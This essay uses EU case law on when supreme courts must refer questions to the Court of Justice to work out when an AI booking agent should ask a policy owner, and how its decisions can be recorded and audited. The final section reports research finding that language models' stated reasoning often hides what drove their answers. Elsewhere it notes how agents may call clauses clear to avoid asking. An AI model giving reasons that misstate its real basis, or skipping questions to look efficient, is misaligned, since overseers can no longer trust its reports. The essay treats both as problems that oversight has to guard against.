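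Long and colleagues evaluated the system in a two-day laboratory simulation with ten participants, three real deployments and a technical evaluation. Over time, participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more. They still needed control at points of uncertainty, including flags for cases outside the policies. These results are encouraging for asking questions and storing the answers, but greater reliance does not show that the stored rules were right for later cases, because people can also come to rely on a rule that is too broad. The two-day simulation was too short for many answers to go out of date. In Lee's example, the user owns the policies, so the agent never has to work out who has authority to answer.

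### Stale, conflicting and informal answers

An earlier answer can still apply after a policy is revised. If the company changes its hotel rules and leaves section 4 alone, the ruling on connecting flights probably still stands. But the agent also needs to check the rest of the policy, because a change elsewhere can affect what section 4 means. If the new version defines "flight" in its opening section, for example, the old ruling may no longer fit. In *CILFIT*, the Court of Justice similarly required national courts to read a provision in its context and as the law stands on the date when they apply it. A new head of travel is a weaker reason for doubt, because her predecessor made the ruling on behalf of the office.

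Old answers can also be wrong. The CJEU has expressly reversed its own case law, for example in *Metock* in 2008, and it could do so because national courts were free to refer the question again. An agent that treats a stored ruling as final gives the head of travel no such chance to correct it. If the agent has a relevant fact or argument that she did not have when she ruled, such as a group of travellers for whom the ruling produces an absurd result, it should raise it with her.

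An owner's answers can also conflict. Suppose the head of travel rules in March that connecting flights count together, and in May tells another agent that each flight counts separately. If she mentions the March ruling in May, the May answer replaces it. If she doesn't, she may have forgotten it, or the other agent may have described a different trip. The agent should then send her both answers and ask which one applies. It should not choose the one that suits the booking, and taking the newest by default would let a hasty reply override a careful one.

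An informal answer can be good enough if it comes from the right person. The Court's earlier decisions count regardless of the proceedings they came from. Similarly, a company can accept a ruling that the head of travel gave in a chat message or while deciding a traveller's appeal, provided that the ruling has enough detail for the agent to fill in the record. If it doesn't, the agent can write out the entry and ask her to confirm it. The agent should not rely on a traveller's report that "she told me last year that connections count", because the traveller gains from it, but the agent can pass the report on to the head of travel.

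An agent's own past bookings do not settle what a policy means. Under EU law, only decisions of the Court of Justice can make a point acte éclairé (already settled), and a national supreme court cannot escape its duty to refer a question by citing its own earlier judgments. Similarly, if an agent has put 500 travellers with connecting flights in economy and nobody has complained, the head of travel still has not ruled on what the clause means.

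## When a reading is obvious enough not to ask (acte clair)

An agent may still be able to decide without asking if only one reading of the policy makes sense, even when the answer would change the outcome and the policy owner has never ruled on the question. Lawyers call such a provision an acte clair, French for "clear act". This is the best known of the CILFIT exceptions and the riskiest, because the court that would have to ask also decides whether the meaning is in doubt.

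### The 1982 test

The regulation in *CILFIT* covered certain imported animal products, and the Ministry of Health thought the question of whether it covered wool was too obvious to refer to the Court of Justice. The importers replied that a supreme court had to refer any question about a European regulation, however easy. The Court of Justice largely agreed with the ministry but added the word "reasonable", ruling that a court of last instance may decide alone if the correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt.

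The doctrine came from France, where in principle only the foreign minister could interpret a treaty and the courts applied his interpretation. Judges who wanted more say held that some treaties were clear, so there was nothing to ask the minister. From 1964 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, used the same argument to limit its duty to ask the Court of Justice. Bobek presumes that the Court adopted the doctrine to bring this practice under control. French judges had called texts clear to avoid sending questions to the body with authority to answer them. A company that judges its AI agent by how many bookings it finishes without help gives the agent a reason to find policies clear too.

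The Court of Justice made it hard for a national court to claim that an answer is obvious. The national court must be sure that the Court of Justice and judges in the other member states would find the answer just as obvious. It must also consider the languages, vocabulary and context of EU law, each of which has a counterpart in a company.

EU legislation is equally authentic in all its language versions, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. A company usually has one authoritative text, but employees also read translations, intranet summaries, training slides and related policies that use the same words. Suppose the German translation of the travel clause grants business class for "Flugreisen" over eight hours, and a Flugreise is a journey by air, not a single flight. The translation cannot override the English text, but it shows that the translator, and probably the staff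 in Munich, understood connecting flights to count together toward the eight hours.

EU law also has its own terminology, and a term may mean something different in national law. A judge may therefore think a term is clear only because she knows its national meaning. An AI agent can make the same mistake by relying on general knowledge. If most of the other companies' travel policies it learned from count total flying time, it may read "flights over eight hours" that way, although this company has never adopted that meaning.

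Lastly, a court must read a provision in the light of EU law as a whole and its objectives. If section 7 of the travel policy gives employees a rest day after "journeys over twelve hours", the drafters apparently knew how to refer to a whole trip, which suggests that "flights" in section 4 means something narrower. If the policy's introduction says employees get business class so that they arrive fit for work, that suggests instead that "flights" covers the whole trip, since ten hours in two aircraft are at least as tiring as ten hours in one.

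### What the Court changed in 2021

*Consorzio Italian Management* (C-561/19) arose from a 2006 contract for cleaning stations and other railway premises in Sardinia. The cleaning firms asked for a higher price when their staff costs rose, and the railway company refused. After a first ruling from the Court of Justice, the parties wanted a second reference. In its judgment of 6 October 2021, 39 years after *CILFIT*, the Court kept the three exceptions but adjusted the one for obvious answers.

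| Point | *CILFIT*, 1982 | *Consorzio*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who else must find it obvious | The courts of other member states and the Court of Justice | The other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice |
| Language versions | Interpretation involves comparing them | No need to examine every version, but the court must bear in mind divergences it knows of, especially if the parties point them out and someone has verified them |
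| Rival readings | Not addressed | They create no reasonable doubt if none seems sufficiently plausible to the court |
| Conflicting decisions | Not addressed | A court that knows of them must be particularly vigilant |
| What must be obvious | The correct application | The correct interpretation |

A reading now has to be obvious to fewer readers. In *Cilfit Still Fits*, Millet (2022) takes the view that doubts in the lower courts of other countries no longer matter, though he finds it more debatable to ignore lower courts at home. For an agent, the head of travel corresponds to the Court of Justice. The other courts of last instance correspond to anyone else who applies the clause with nobody to correct them, such as a travel clerk in the Oslo office or a second agent that books trips for a subsidiary. The traveller isn't one of these readers, because she has a stake in the answer, but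 she can tell the agent about a reader who disagrees.

Agreement from other copies of the same model is weak evidence that a reading is obvious, since the copies are likely to share its mistakes. Agreement among the highest courts of 27 countries is persuasive partly because the judges trained in different legal systems and read the law in different languages. A different model may be a better second reader, although only experiments can show how much better. A person who works with the policy can contribute knowledge that no model has.

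Raganelli and Uguz, in *A Pan-European Dialogue among National Courts for a more integrated Europe*, ask whether national courts should discuss a question with one another before deciding whether to refer it to the EU Court of Justice. AI agents could hold such a discussion in seconds. But the majority can talk a single agent out of a well-founded doubt, so each agent should record its own reading before it sees the others'.

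The Court eased the requirement to compare language versions because of human limits, and Millet assumes that checking one or two foreign versions should now be enough. An agent can easily read every translation of a clause, every related policy and the training slides before it books, so a company can reasonably demand the full comparison that judges found impossible. But in a large pile of documents the agent will nearly always find some sentence that differs, perhaps on a slide from 2019, and if every difference counted as doubt it would almost always have to ask.

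A rival reading can be possible without being plausible. The travel clause uses the plural "flights", so someone could argue that an employee with a single eleven-hour flight doesn't qualify. Nobody at the company would defend that reading, so the agent can book business class without asking. Millet finds the Court's paragraph on this distinction convoluted, and adds that an impossible reading is arguably no reading at all. He takes the paragraph to mean that doubt requires several plausible readings, and that far-fetched ones don't count.

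### When other readers disagree

On 9 September 2015 the Court of Justice gave two judgments that are hard to reconcile. In *X and van Dijk* (C-72/14 and C-197/14), the Dutch supreme court faced a question that a lower Dutch court had already referred to the Court of Justice. The Court held that the supreme court could decide the question without making its own reference or waiting for the answer. A lower court's doubt does not in itself prevent a supreme court from finding the point obvious, and the supreme court alone is responsible for judging that.

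In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* (C-160/14), Portuguese courts had contradicted one another on what an EU directive means by a "transfer of a business", and the supreme court settled on its own interpretation without referring the question to the Court of Justice. The people who lost sued the state for damages. The Court of Justice repeated that contradictory decisions do not by themselves create a duty to refer, but it held that the supreme court had been obliged to do so because courts in several member states had struggled with the concept and many had sent it questions.

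Bobek suggests the difference may be that the known disagreement in the Dutch cases was inside one country, while the Portuguese one was part of a wider uncertainty across the Union. He dislikes the distinction, because an interpretation isn't uniform if parts of one country go their own way. In 2021 the Court ruled that a national court that knows of diverging decisions, whether at home or abroad, must be particularly vigilant but may still conclude that the answer is obvious.

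An authority that is not a court can also disagree with a judge's reading. In *Intermodal Transports* (C-495/03), another country's customs office had apparently classified similar goods under a different heading. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to take particular care but could still find its own classification obvious. Millet thinks that national courts should give weight to readings by such authorities, since a ministerial circular that contradicts a judge's reading is a fair sign of doubt. In a company, most recorded readings come from people other than the policy owner, such as the travel desk that wrote the intranet page. These readings don't settle what the policy means, but one that conflicts with the agent's own can be evidence that the meaning is unclear.

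An agent should treat conflicting decisions within the company differently from a disagreement with its reviewer about a single booking. If the Oslo office has given business class to travellers with two five-hour flights and the agent has been booking economy for the same kind of trip, the company is already following two rules, and the agent should ask even if it is sure that Oslo is wrong. Bobek argued that courts should do the same when final decisions conflict. If an agent and its reviewer disagree about a single booking, one of them may have misread the clause, so rereading it is a sensible first step.

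*X and van Dijk* is a poor model for a company. A supreme court may wait two years for the answer to another court's reference. If the head of travel already has a colleague's question in her inbox, an agent may only have to wait until the afternoon, and joining that question adds nothing to her work.

Koutrakos (2021), in *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort*, notes that the judgment gives parties who want a reference a reason to collect evidence of conflicting decisions. An employee could do the same by forwarding a colleague's ticket. She will naturally forward one that helps her, so the agent should check that the two trips are alike.

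### When a wrong answer counts as proof of doubt

The Court of Justice was much stricter when it reviewed a failure to ask in *Commission v France* (C-416/17), decided in October 2018. In two judgments on a French tax scheme, the Conseil d'État had departed from the Court's earlier ruling on a British scheme because it considered the French scheme different, and it had not referred the question to the Court. According to the Court, the Conseil d'État could not be certain that its reasoning would be equally obvious to the Court. The Conseil d'État's interpretation turned out to differ from the Court's own, which implied that reasonable doubt had existed when it ruled. The Court found France in breach of the Treaty for the missing reference, the first time it had made such a finding.

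Inferring from a wrong answer that the question was hard is logically doubtful, because people misread clear rules. A correct answer doesn't prove that the question was easy either, since it may have been a lucky guess. Bobek accepts that there was reasonable doubt in the French case. He objects that the Court stated the general criterion without applying any of the specific checks from *CILFIT*, and that it moved from a light touch in *X and van Dijk* to "a tight grip" without explaining the change.

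In the French case, the Conseil d'État went wrong by distinguishing an earlier ruling, or finding that it didn't cover the case, and an agent that does the same should be slow to call its reasoning obvious. If the head of travel has ruled that connecting flights count together and the agent decides that the ruling doesn't apply because these flights are with two different airlines, it is narrowing her ruling on its own authority. Whenever she overturns a reading that an agent had called obvious, the company should treat this more as a warning than as a ground for blame, and check what else the agent called obvious for similar reasons.

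The required certainty can also depend on the kind of decision. In *Association France Nature Environnement* (C-379/15), the Court of Justice held that a court of last instance must refer the question to it if there is "the slightest doubt" about using the exceptional power to keep some effects of a national measure that broke EU law. By analogy, an agent that wants to leave in place a booking that breaches the policy should need more than a reading that seems clear before it decides not to ask the owner.

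### Bobek's alternative

Bobek's Opinion in the Italian case is the fullest attack on the *CILFIT* test. He objects that the duty to refer concerns a country's case law, while the exception depends on one judge's doubts. He also argues that nobody can comply with the test, because no court can meet every condition, and letting each court choose which conditions to apply would make enforcement of the duty arbitrary.

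Earlier Advocates General had made similar complaints. In a customs case about whether certain women's garments were pyjamas, Francis Jacobs warned that applying the test strictly would send every question of Community law to Luxembourg. He also noted that the Court itself rarely seemed to compare all the language versions. The Community had seven official languages in 1982, and the EU has 24 today. Nils Wahl thought a court would almost never encounter a true acte clair.

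Bobek proposed that a court of last instance should have to refer a question only if three conditions hold together:

1. The case raises a general issue of interpretation, as opposed to application.
2. The provision objectively has more than one reasonably possible interpretation.
3. The court cannot infer the answer from the existing case law, or wants to depart from it.

Bobek's examples for the first condition come from the rules on compensation for air passengers, which excuse an airline if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption. The Court defined these early on as events outside the airline's normal activity and beyond its control. National courts later asked it about a bird strike, a volcanic eruption, an unruly passenger and a damaged tyre. In Bobek's view, the definition had already settled the rule, and a court hearing a case about a deer on the runway should apply it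 without asking the Court. Similarly, if a refund policy accepts late returns in "exceptional circumstances" and its owner has defined them as events beyond the customer's control, an agent needn't ask separately about a flood and a hospital stay.

The second condition requires a court to identify the alternative readings it must choose between, not just report that it does not know. The readings can come from the parties, earlier judgments or the court itself, and Bobek does not expect judges to search other countries' case law for them. This suits agents well, because an agent that has already worked out the defensible readings to see whether they change the outcome can then check whether more than one of those readings is reasonable.

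Bobek's test does not require a court to ask about a question that will not come up again. Suppose a nine-hour flight stops for an hour to refuel, the airline is dropping the route next week, and no other route has such a stop. There is real doubt about whether the clause counts this as one flight or two. Under *CILFIT* a court in the agent's position would have to ask, while under Bobek's conditions it could decide alone, because no later case depends on the answer. That spares the head of travel a question but gives the traveller less protection. Bobek anticipated the criticism that he neglects the individual. He answered that *CILFIT* made the duty to ask depend on the individual case without giving the individual any right to enforce it, and that objective conditions would give the parties more to argue with than a judge's state of mind.

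### Why the Court kept its test, and how much it changed

The German government and the European Commission had urged the Court to leave *CILFIT* alone, the Germans because it had stood the test of time. The French government wanted to limit the duty to refer to important questions and those on which national courts might diverge. Millet offers several explanations for the outcome. Some constitutional courts were challenging the authority of EU law at the time, and Poland, Hungary and Romania had limited references, so loosening the duty might have disrupted the whole procedure. Overruling an old judgment can also harm legal certainty and the Court's reputation. And the test is vague, which leaves national courts discretion they may like. Millet had worked on the draft of Bobek's Opinion as a member of his staff, so he knew the arguments well, but his explanations are informed guesses about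 what the judges thought.

Scholars disagree about how much the 2021 judgment changed. Morten Broberg and Niels Fenger wrote in 2022 that the Court had overhauled the test and significantly relaxed it. Millet, who cites them, sees limited clarifications. He grants that these clarifications make the assessment easier, but says most of them raise new questions of interpretation and leave the outcome about as hard to predict as before. Koutrakos also reads the judgment as reaffirming the older case law, with pragmatic guidance added.

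The two views partly answer different questions. The test is looser on paper, because a court may now disregard implausible readings and language versions it has never looked at. But it may be no more predictable, because the same judge still decides what is "sufficiently plausible". Millet also thinks the Court has in substance adopted Bobek's condition about alternative readings. If he is right, the official test is closer to the rejected one than the Court's loyalty to *CILFIT* suggests.

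### How courts use the exception

National courts often use standards of their own. Millet cites a 2011 study by Fenger and Broberg and a May 2019 research note from the Court's research department on how courts of last instance apply *CILFIT*. Bobek gives examples. The French supreme courts frequently refer only if there is a "serious difficulty" in interpreting EU law, which is a much looser duty than *CILFIT* imposes. Other supreme courts look at the nature of the question, whatever doubts they have. In some countries a constitutional court reviews failures to refer, but it intervenes only if the other court's reading of EU law was obviously untenable or arbitrary, and it often checks that the other court gave proper reasons.

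Millet, citing empirical work by Jasper Krommendijk, observes that national courts still send plenty of references despite these looser standards. This is only some comfort for a company that cannot make its agent follow the strict test, because the number of references doesn't show which questions courts should have referred but didn't. Similarly, a head of travel who receives five sensible questions a week can't tell from them which doubts her agent resolved alone.

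### The two five-hour flights

The agent prefers to count the colleague's two five-hour flights separately, because the clause refers to flights, not journeys. This also matches everyday speech, where a flight runs from one take-off to one landing, although that usage comes from outside the company. If the rest day in section 7 depends on "journeys", that also supports this reading.

The German translation supports adding the flights up, and so does the purpose, if business class is there so that people arrive fit for work. A clerk in Munich who works from the German text would probably add them up. The head of travel may never have thought about connections, and she has already accepted business class for a nonstop traveller who spends one hour longer in the air. The agent cannot be convinced that separate counting is equally obvious to both of them, so the clause is not clear for this trip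 and the agent should ask. Bobek's conditions also favour asking, because the point will recur, both readings are reasonable and nobody has ruled on it.

The agent can reach this conclusion and still believe its own reading is better. It may think there is an 80% chance that the head of travel would agree. That is a good reason to propose separate counting when it asks, but it still leaves reasonable doubt. If its estimates were accurate, an agent that treated 80% as obvious would misread one such clause in five and repeat the mistake in every later booking under that clause.

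The acte clair test depends only on how clear the rule is, not on how much trouble it would be to wait for an answer, and a court may not skip a reference because the case is small. A company may want to weigh both, but it should do so openly. An agent that calls a clause clear because asking would be inconvenient hides the doubt from the policy owner.

### Who checks an agent that has no doubt

An agent that sees only one reading of a clause will find it obvious, and checking that judgment relies on the same understanding that missed the other reading. The *CILFIT* test is meant to address this by making a national court consider whether other courts would find the reading equally obvious. But the national court has to judge what those courts would think without asking them, so the check still depends on the judge's own understanding.

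The Court of Justice has gone back and forth on how far to trust a national court's own conviction that a reading is obvious. It trusted that conviction in *X and van Dijk*, but in *Ferreira da Silva* it held in effect that the judges should have realised the point was not obvious. Nils Wahl defended the trusting approach, arguing that a court of last instance that is sure enough to take the responsibility, and possibly the blame, for deciding a point alone should be entitled to do so. His argument depends on the blame, because judges who put their names to a judgment that other lawyers will criticise have a reason to hesitate before they call a point obvious. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, so the company has to make it hesitate in some other way.

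Feedback makes the problem worse, because the head of travel will tell the agent when it asks about something obvious, perhaps with some irritation, but the agent usually hears nothing when it fails to ask about something doubtful. If its developers adjust it based on her reactions, it will learn to ask less, whether or not its questions were good.

Signs that do not depend on the agent's confidence offer a partial remedy. A company can require the agent to ask whenever two offices have decided the same point differently, an authorised translation diverges from the main text, or a traveller puts forward a reasoned reading that the agent cannot rule out from the policy itself. The last rule follows Bobek, who expected judges to deal with problems the parties raise but not to go looking for others. Applying these signs still takes some judgment, for example to decide whether two offices really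 faced the same point, but an agent is more likely to notice them than to doubt a reading it finds obvious.

The head of travel can also check a sample of the readings the agent treated as obvious. Suppose there are 200 in a year, and she picks 20 at random and interprets those clauses herself before seeing what the agent decided. If she disagrees with the agent on three, its judgment of what is obvious is unreliable, though with a sample this small the true share of disagreements could be anywhere from about one in thirty to more than one in three. She has to sample readings rather than bookings, because 20 random bookings might all fall under the same easy clause. To make this check possible, the agent must record the clause, its reading and a short reason each time it decides not to ask. The check will miss cases where the agent didn't notice it was interpreting anything, because it will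 have recorded nothing.

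## Giving reasons for not asking

If a judge decides without explanation that an answer is obvious, nobody can tell whether she thought hard about it or not at all. For almost four decades after *CILFIT*, the Court of Justice did not require courts of last instance to explain why they had not referred a question. Sweden imposed this duty on its courts in 2006, after the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against it. Nilsson notes in *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral* that Sweden was the first country to do so by legislation.

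In 2021, the Court introduced its own rule in paragraph 51 of *Consorzio Italian Management*. A court of last instance that does not refer a question must show in its decision that one of the three exceptions applies. The Court linked this duty to the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Courts that choose their appeals

Many supreme courts hear only the appeals they select, so a court could turn a case away as unimportant without looking at the question of EU law in it. In *KUBERA* (C-144/23), a Slovenian case decided on 15 October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that a supreme court must check whether it has to refer such a question, and give reasons if it does not refer it, even when it is only deciding whether to hear the appeal. It may still reject an appeal on purely procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, if the rule treats EU claims no worse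 than domestic ones and does not make EU claims practically impossible to bring.

Companies put filters in front of AI agents too. Suppose a booking system sends every trip with a fare under €1,000 to a simple program that buys the cheapest seat, and sends only more expensive trips to the agent that reads the travel policy. The colleague with two five-hour flights has an economy fare of €900, so the program books her in economy without checking section 4. The engineer who set the €1,000 limit has in effect decided what "flights over eight hours" means for the colleague's trip. The check for an unclear clause has to come before such a filter or be part of it.

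### The Dutch objection about volume

*Remling* concerned how the duty applies to a court with a heavy caseload. A.M., the Moroccan father of Dutch children, claimed a right of residence that EU law can give to a parent on whom a child with EU citizenship depends. The district court held that he had to prove that his children had no residence permit in Spain and could not get one. He disputed this on appeal and repeated his request for a referral.

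Dutch immigration law allowed the Council of State to dismiss the appeal by stating that it raised no question that needed an answer for the uniformity or development of the law, and adding, "There is no need to give further reasons for this finding."

The Council of State had a serious defence of this practice. The legislature wanted to allow an appeal in every immigration case, and short dismissals left the judges time for the appeals that mattered. The court's immigration chamber gave only summary reasons in about 9,400 (85%) of its 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023. Many appellants asked for a referral, some without saying why. The court added that it examined every appeal in full, even when the judgment did not show it, and that the district court had already heard the parties and written a full judgment.

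The CJEU accepted that a state may want to save its judges' time, but it did not exempt courts with heavy caseloads from giving reasons. A court of last instance must always set out "specifically and concretely" why an exception to the duty to refer applies. It must do so whenever a party relies on EU law, or when the court has the power or the duty to raise EU law itself, even if nobody has asked for a referral. The CJEU reasoned that a referral is a dialogue between courts which the parties do not control, so a court's duty to explain why it did not refer cannot depend on the parties asking for a referral.

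The judgment gives no estimate of how much time writing specific reasons would take. If each took fifteen minutes, the Dutch chamber would have needed about 590 extra hours a year, a real but probably bearable burden. An AI agent can write a reason in seconds, so for a company the scarce resource is the reader's time.

A later case suggests that the law on A.M.'s situation was less settled than a standard sentence implies. In *Safi* (C-147/24), the same Dutch district court asked the Court of Justice of the EU about a Moroccan mother with a Dutch son and a past right of residence in Spain. On 4 June 2026 the Grand Chamber held that a right to live in Spain does not in itself rule out a right to stay in the Netherlands with the child. A.M.'s appeal was partly about who has to prove what, so *Safi* does not show that the Council of State misread the law in his case.

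### How much a court has to write

Paragraphs 33 to 37 of *Remling* set out how much explanation each kind of refusal needs.

| Ground for not referring | What the court has to write |
|---|---|
| No answer could affect the outcome | As a rule, a short reason |
| The CJEU has answered a materially identical question | A reference to that ruling |
| Established case law settles the point, but the question is not identical | Possibly a fuller explanation |
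| The answer is obvious | As a rule, a fuller explanation of why the other courts of last instance and the CJEU would find it equally obvious |
| The lower court has already explained which exception applies and why | An express statement that the court adopts those reasons |

The more the court relies on its own judgment, the more it has to write. Even when the answer is obvious, it does not have to prove in detail that the other courts would read the text the same way, which would be close to impossible without asking them.

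Adopting the lower court's reasons can save a busy supreme court work, but only if the lower court dealt with the question of referral. The Council of State also said that it sometimes reached the district court's result on different grounds, and in those cases it has to write its own reasons.

### The narrower rule in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU institution. Its rule on refusals to refer comes from the Convention's right to a fair hearing. In *Baydar v. the Netherlands* (2018), it accepted a law that let the Dutch supreme court dismiss an appeal with summary reasons, much like the law in *Remling*.

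The European Court of Human Rights requires a court to give reasons for refusing a referral only when a party has asked for one and argued for it. Two German cases from December 2025 illustrate this. In *Gondert v. Germany* (2025), the Strasbourg court found a violation because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had given no reasons for refusing a referral that Gondert had explicitly requested and supported with detailed submissions. In *Claudio De Simone against Germany* (2025), the applicant had never asked the Federal Court of Justice for a referral, and the Strasbourg court unanimously declared his application inadmissible, as reported in *Flash News CEDH No 8 25* (2025), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts.

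Nilsson adds that the more precise a party's request is, the more the national court has to write in reply. He argues that supreme courts should have to give reasons for not referring a question even when no party has asked for a referral, because a duty that depends on requests leaves gaps. *Remling* largely adopts that position for EU law.

A company should prefer the Luxembourg rule. If its agent explained itself only to travellers who asked whether the head of travel had been consulted, the explanations would go to employees who already knew the clause was doubtful. Strasbourg's review is also limited to whether a national court gave the required reasons, and does not cover errors in them, according to *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law. A company can automate a check like that for every record, but somebody still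 needs to judge whether the reasons are good.

### What happens after a wrongful refusal

The Court of Justice held in *Köbler* in 2003 that a state may have to compensate people harmed by a supreme court's breach of EU law. Köbler, an Austrian professor, had claimed a pay supplement for long service. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court referred a question about the supplement to the Court of Justice, but withdrew the question when the Court of Justice's registry pointed out an earlier ruling. It then misread that ruling and decided against him. The Court of Justice found that this breached EU law, but that the breach was not manifest enough to require compensation.

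Claimants must show that the rule was meant to give them rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused their loss. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) summarises two judgments of 8 September 2026 that clarify what a missing referral adds to a claim.

A Romanian farmer applied for aid on 264.71 hectares, and inspectors accepted only 180.62. In 2012 the Court of Appeal in Bucharest refused to refer a question about the rules to the Court of Justice, and he sued the state. The Court of Justice held that a failure to refer can never by itself make the state liable. The state must also have breached another rule that gives the claimant rights, and the rule on measuring farmland exists to protect the EU's money, not farmers.

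The other judgment concerns the Air Atlantis workers in *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, who were dismissed in 1993. Portuguese courts rejected their claim for damages even after the 2015 ruling in their favour, partly because that ruling relied on case law later than the supreme court's 2009 decision. The Court of Justice of the EU replied that the answer was already apparent from older case law. It also counted the supreme court's failure to refer the question as a sign of a serious breach. It considered the breach inexcusable because the supreme court must have known that another referral, already pending in Luxembourg, concerned the approach it was taking. The Portuguese courts still have to confirm that the breach was serious enough and caused the loss.

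The point about the pending request is in tension with *X and van Dijk*, where the Court let a supreme court decide without waiting for the answer to someone else's question. The two are consistent if a pending question creates no duty to wait but makes a mistake harder to excuse. On that view, an agent that wrongly books economy, knowing that the head of travel is already considering the question of connecting flights, has a worse excuse than one that did not know this.

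Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, wrote a few months before these judgments that liability had so far been more an academic construct than an effective remedy. The workers' case may be an exception, but a remedy still undecided 33 years after the dismissals is a weak deterrent. The European Commission can also bring a state before the Court when the state's judges fail to refer, as it did successfully in *Commission v France*.

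States have sometimes threatened judges with personal liability for not referring questions, which can lead to too many referrals. Italy's Council of State thought the national rules on fuel warehouses were compatible with EU law. But when Centro Petroli Roma, an energy company that had lost its warehouse licence, requested a referral, the court granted it and asked how the acte clair exception worked. When the company repeated its request, the judges referred again, noting that national law might make them personally liable if they refused.

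In *Centro Petroli Roma* (C-386/24), decided on 11 June 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held that judges may be personally liable only in exceptional cases, where they seriously violate the law, act arbitrarily or deny justice. A judge who gives reasons for refusing a request to refer a question to the Court does not become liable merely because she refused.

A company faces the same choice when it decides what to penalise in an agent. If developers mark the agent down for every question it failed to ask, it will probably learn to ask about everything, just as the Italian judges asked about a rule they thought was fine. If they instead mark it down for giving no reason, or an empty one, for not asking, it can still decide clear cases itself. The Romanian judgment suggests a further distinction. If the agent misread a clause without asking, the company should correct the traveller's booking,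 but if it should have asked and still booked correctly, only the agent's habits need correcting.

### Whether reasons change decisions

Several commentators doubt that the duty to give reasons will lead to more referrals. *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* points out that the Court left the three exceptions unchanged and did not explain how much detail counts as "specific and concrete". The parties have a right to an explanation but still have no right to a referral. The commentary mainly expects "better explained refusals", although it grants that courts now have to disclose an assessment that judges used to keep to themselves.

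Hilpold sees a loophole in letting courts give only brief reasons when they find a question irrelevant. The court itself judges relevance, so one that is reluctant to refer a difficult question can call it irrelevant. She also cites the uneven number of references, with Italian courts sending 110 in 2025 and those of Estonia, Croatia, Luxembourg and Malta sending one each.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Italy has roughly a hundred times as many inhabitants as Malta, so the two countries send references at about the same rate per person, and Luxembourg's rate is only a little lower. Croatia's rate is only about one-seventh of Italy's, but one year's figures for a small country can be due to chance.

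The critics are probably right that a determined judge can get around the duty to give reasons through careful wording. The duty should help more with careless decisions, because a judge who must explain why other courts would find her reading obvious has to think about those courts at least briefly. This effect is plausible, but the commentators offer no measurements of it. An agent's written reason is also useful when it doesn't change the decision, because the company can check it.

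### A record for questions the agent did not ask

When an agent decides not to ask a policy's owner what a clause means, it should record the clause, the policy version, the ground for not asking, the reason and the action. The three entries below, one for each exception, assume that the head of travel has already ruled on connecting flights.

An irrelevant question:

> The trip is two three-hour flights on one ticket, with a one-hour layover. Section 4 (version of 1 March) is unclear on whether the layover counts towards the eight hours. Flying time is six hours and the whole journey takes seven, so I booked economy, which is right under both readings.

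A question that the policy owner has already answered:

> The trip is three three-hour flights on one ticket. I applied section 4 of the policy, in the version of 1 March. On 12 March the head of travel ruled that connecting flights on one ticket count together, because hours in the air are what tire people. She was asked about two flights, but her reason applies equally to three. The total is nine hours, so I booked business class.

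An obvious answer:

> I booked business class for a nonstop flight from Frankfurt to San Francisco under section 4, version of 1 March. The flight spends eleven hours in the air, leaving at 13:00 and landing at 15:00 local time. Someone could measure it by the printed times, which are two hours apart, and book economy. I reject that reading because the return flight would then last twenty hours, and the same route would qualify in one direction only. The travel desk's intranet page lists this route as eleven hours, and the Oslo and Munich offices book business class on it. I found no ruling or decision against this reading.

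The first entry is longer than *Remling* requires, to close Hilpold's loophole. It gives the readings and their results, so a reviewer can check the results and notice if a reading is missing. She couldn't do that with a bare statement that the question was irrelevant. The last entry names the rival reading and the people who might hold it. If an agent can't name anyone else who would read the clause its way, it has a good reason to ask.

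If 300 employees fly nonstop to San Francisco in a year, the agent can write the last entry once and refer to it for the other 299, much as a supreme court can adopt a lower court's reasons. Reusing the entry doesn't move it from "obvious" to "already answered".

A second agent that handles complaints can adopt the first agent's entry too, if the entry covers the traveller's complaint. If she raises a new argument, for example that the airline scheduled a refuelling stop, the second agent has to answer it or take it to the head of travel.

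### Who reads the records

A simple program can check every record for missing fields and redo the arithmetic in the entries about irrelevance. Anyone with access to the stored rulings can check whether a cited ruling exists, whether the policy has changed since, and whether the ruling covers the trip. Only the head of travel can confirm that she would have found a reading obvious, so she should spend her limited time mainly on entries that rely on that reason.

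The policy's owner shouldn't pick the sample herself, because she answers for the travel budget and has little reason to look for bookings where the agent was too strict. An internal auditor with no stake in travel costs can draw the entries at random, include some from each office, and report the owner's answers. The auditor should also draw some bookings with no entry, to catch unclear cases the agent missed.

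The traveller can also check the agent's reason with little extra effort if it appears in the booking confirmation. A line such as "Economy, because both ways of counting your hours come to less than eight" lets her spot a wrong flight time or a reading of the policy that nobody considered. Some employees will argue about every ticket, but an objection to a stated reason is easier to deal with than a general complaint. The auditor is still necessary because travellers tend not to complain about mistakes in their favour.

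### When the stated reason is not the real one

All of this assumes that the agent's stated reason has something to do with its decision. Experiments on language models show that this isn't always so. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, and their step-by-step explanations justified that choice without mentioning the pattern.

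Models that reason at length before answering did better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used questions with no hints. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This kind of rationalisation appeared in about 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but in well under 1% for several stronger models.

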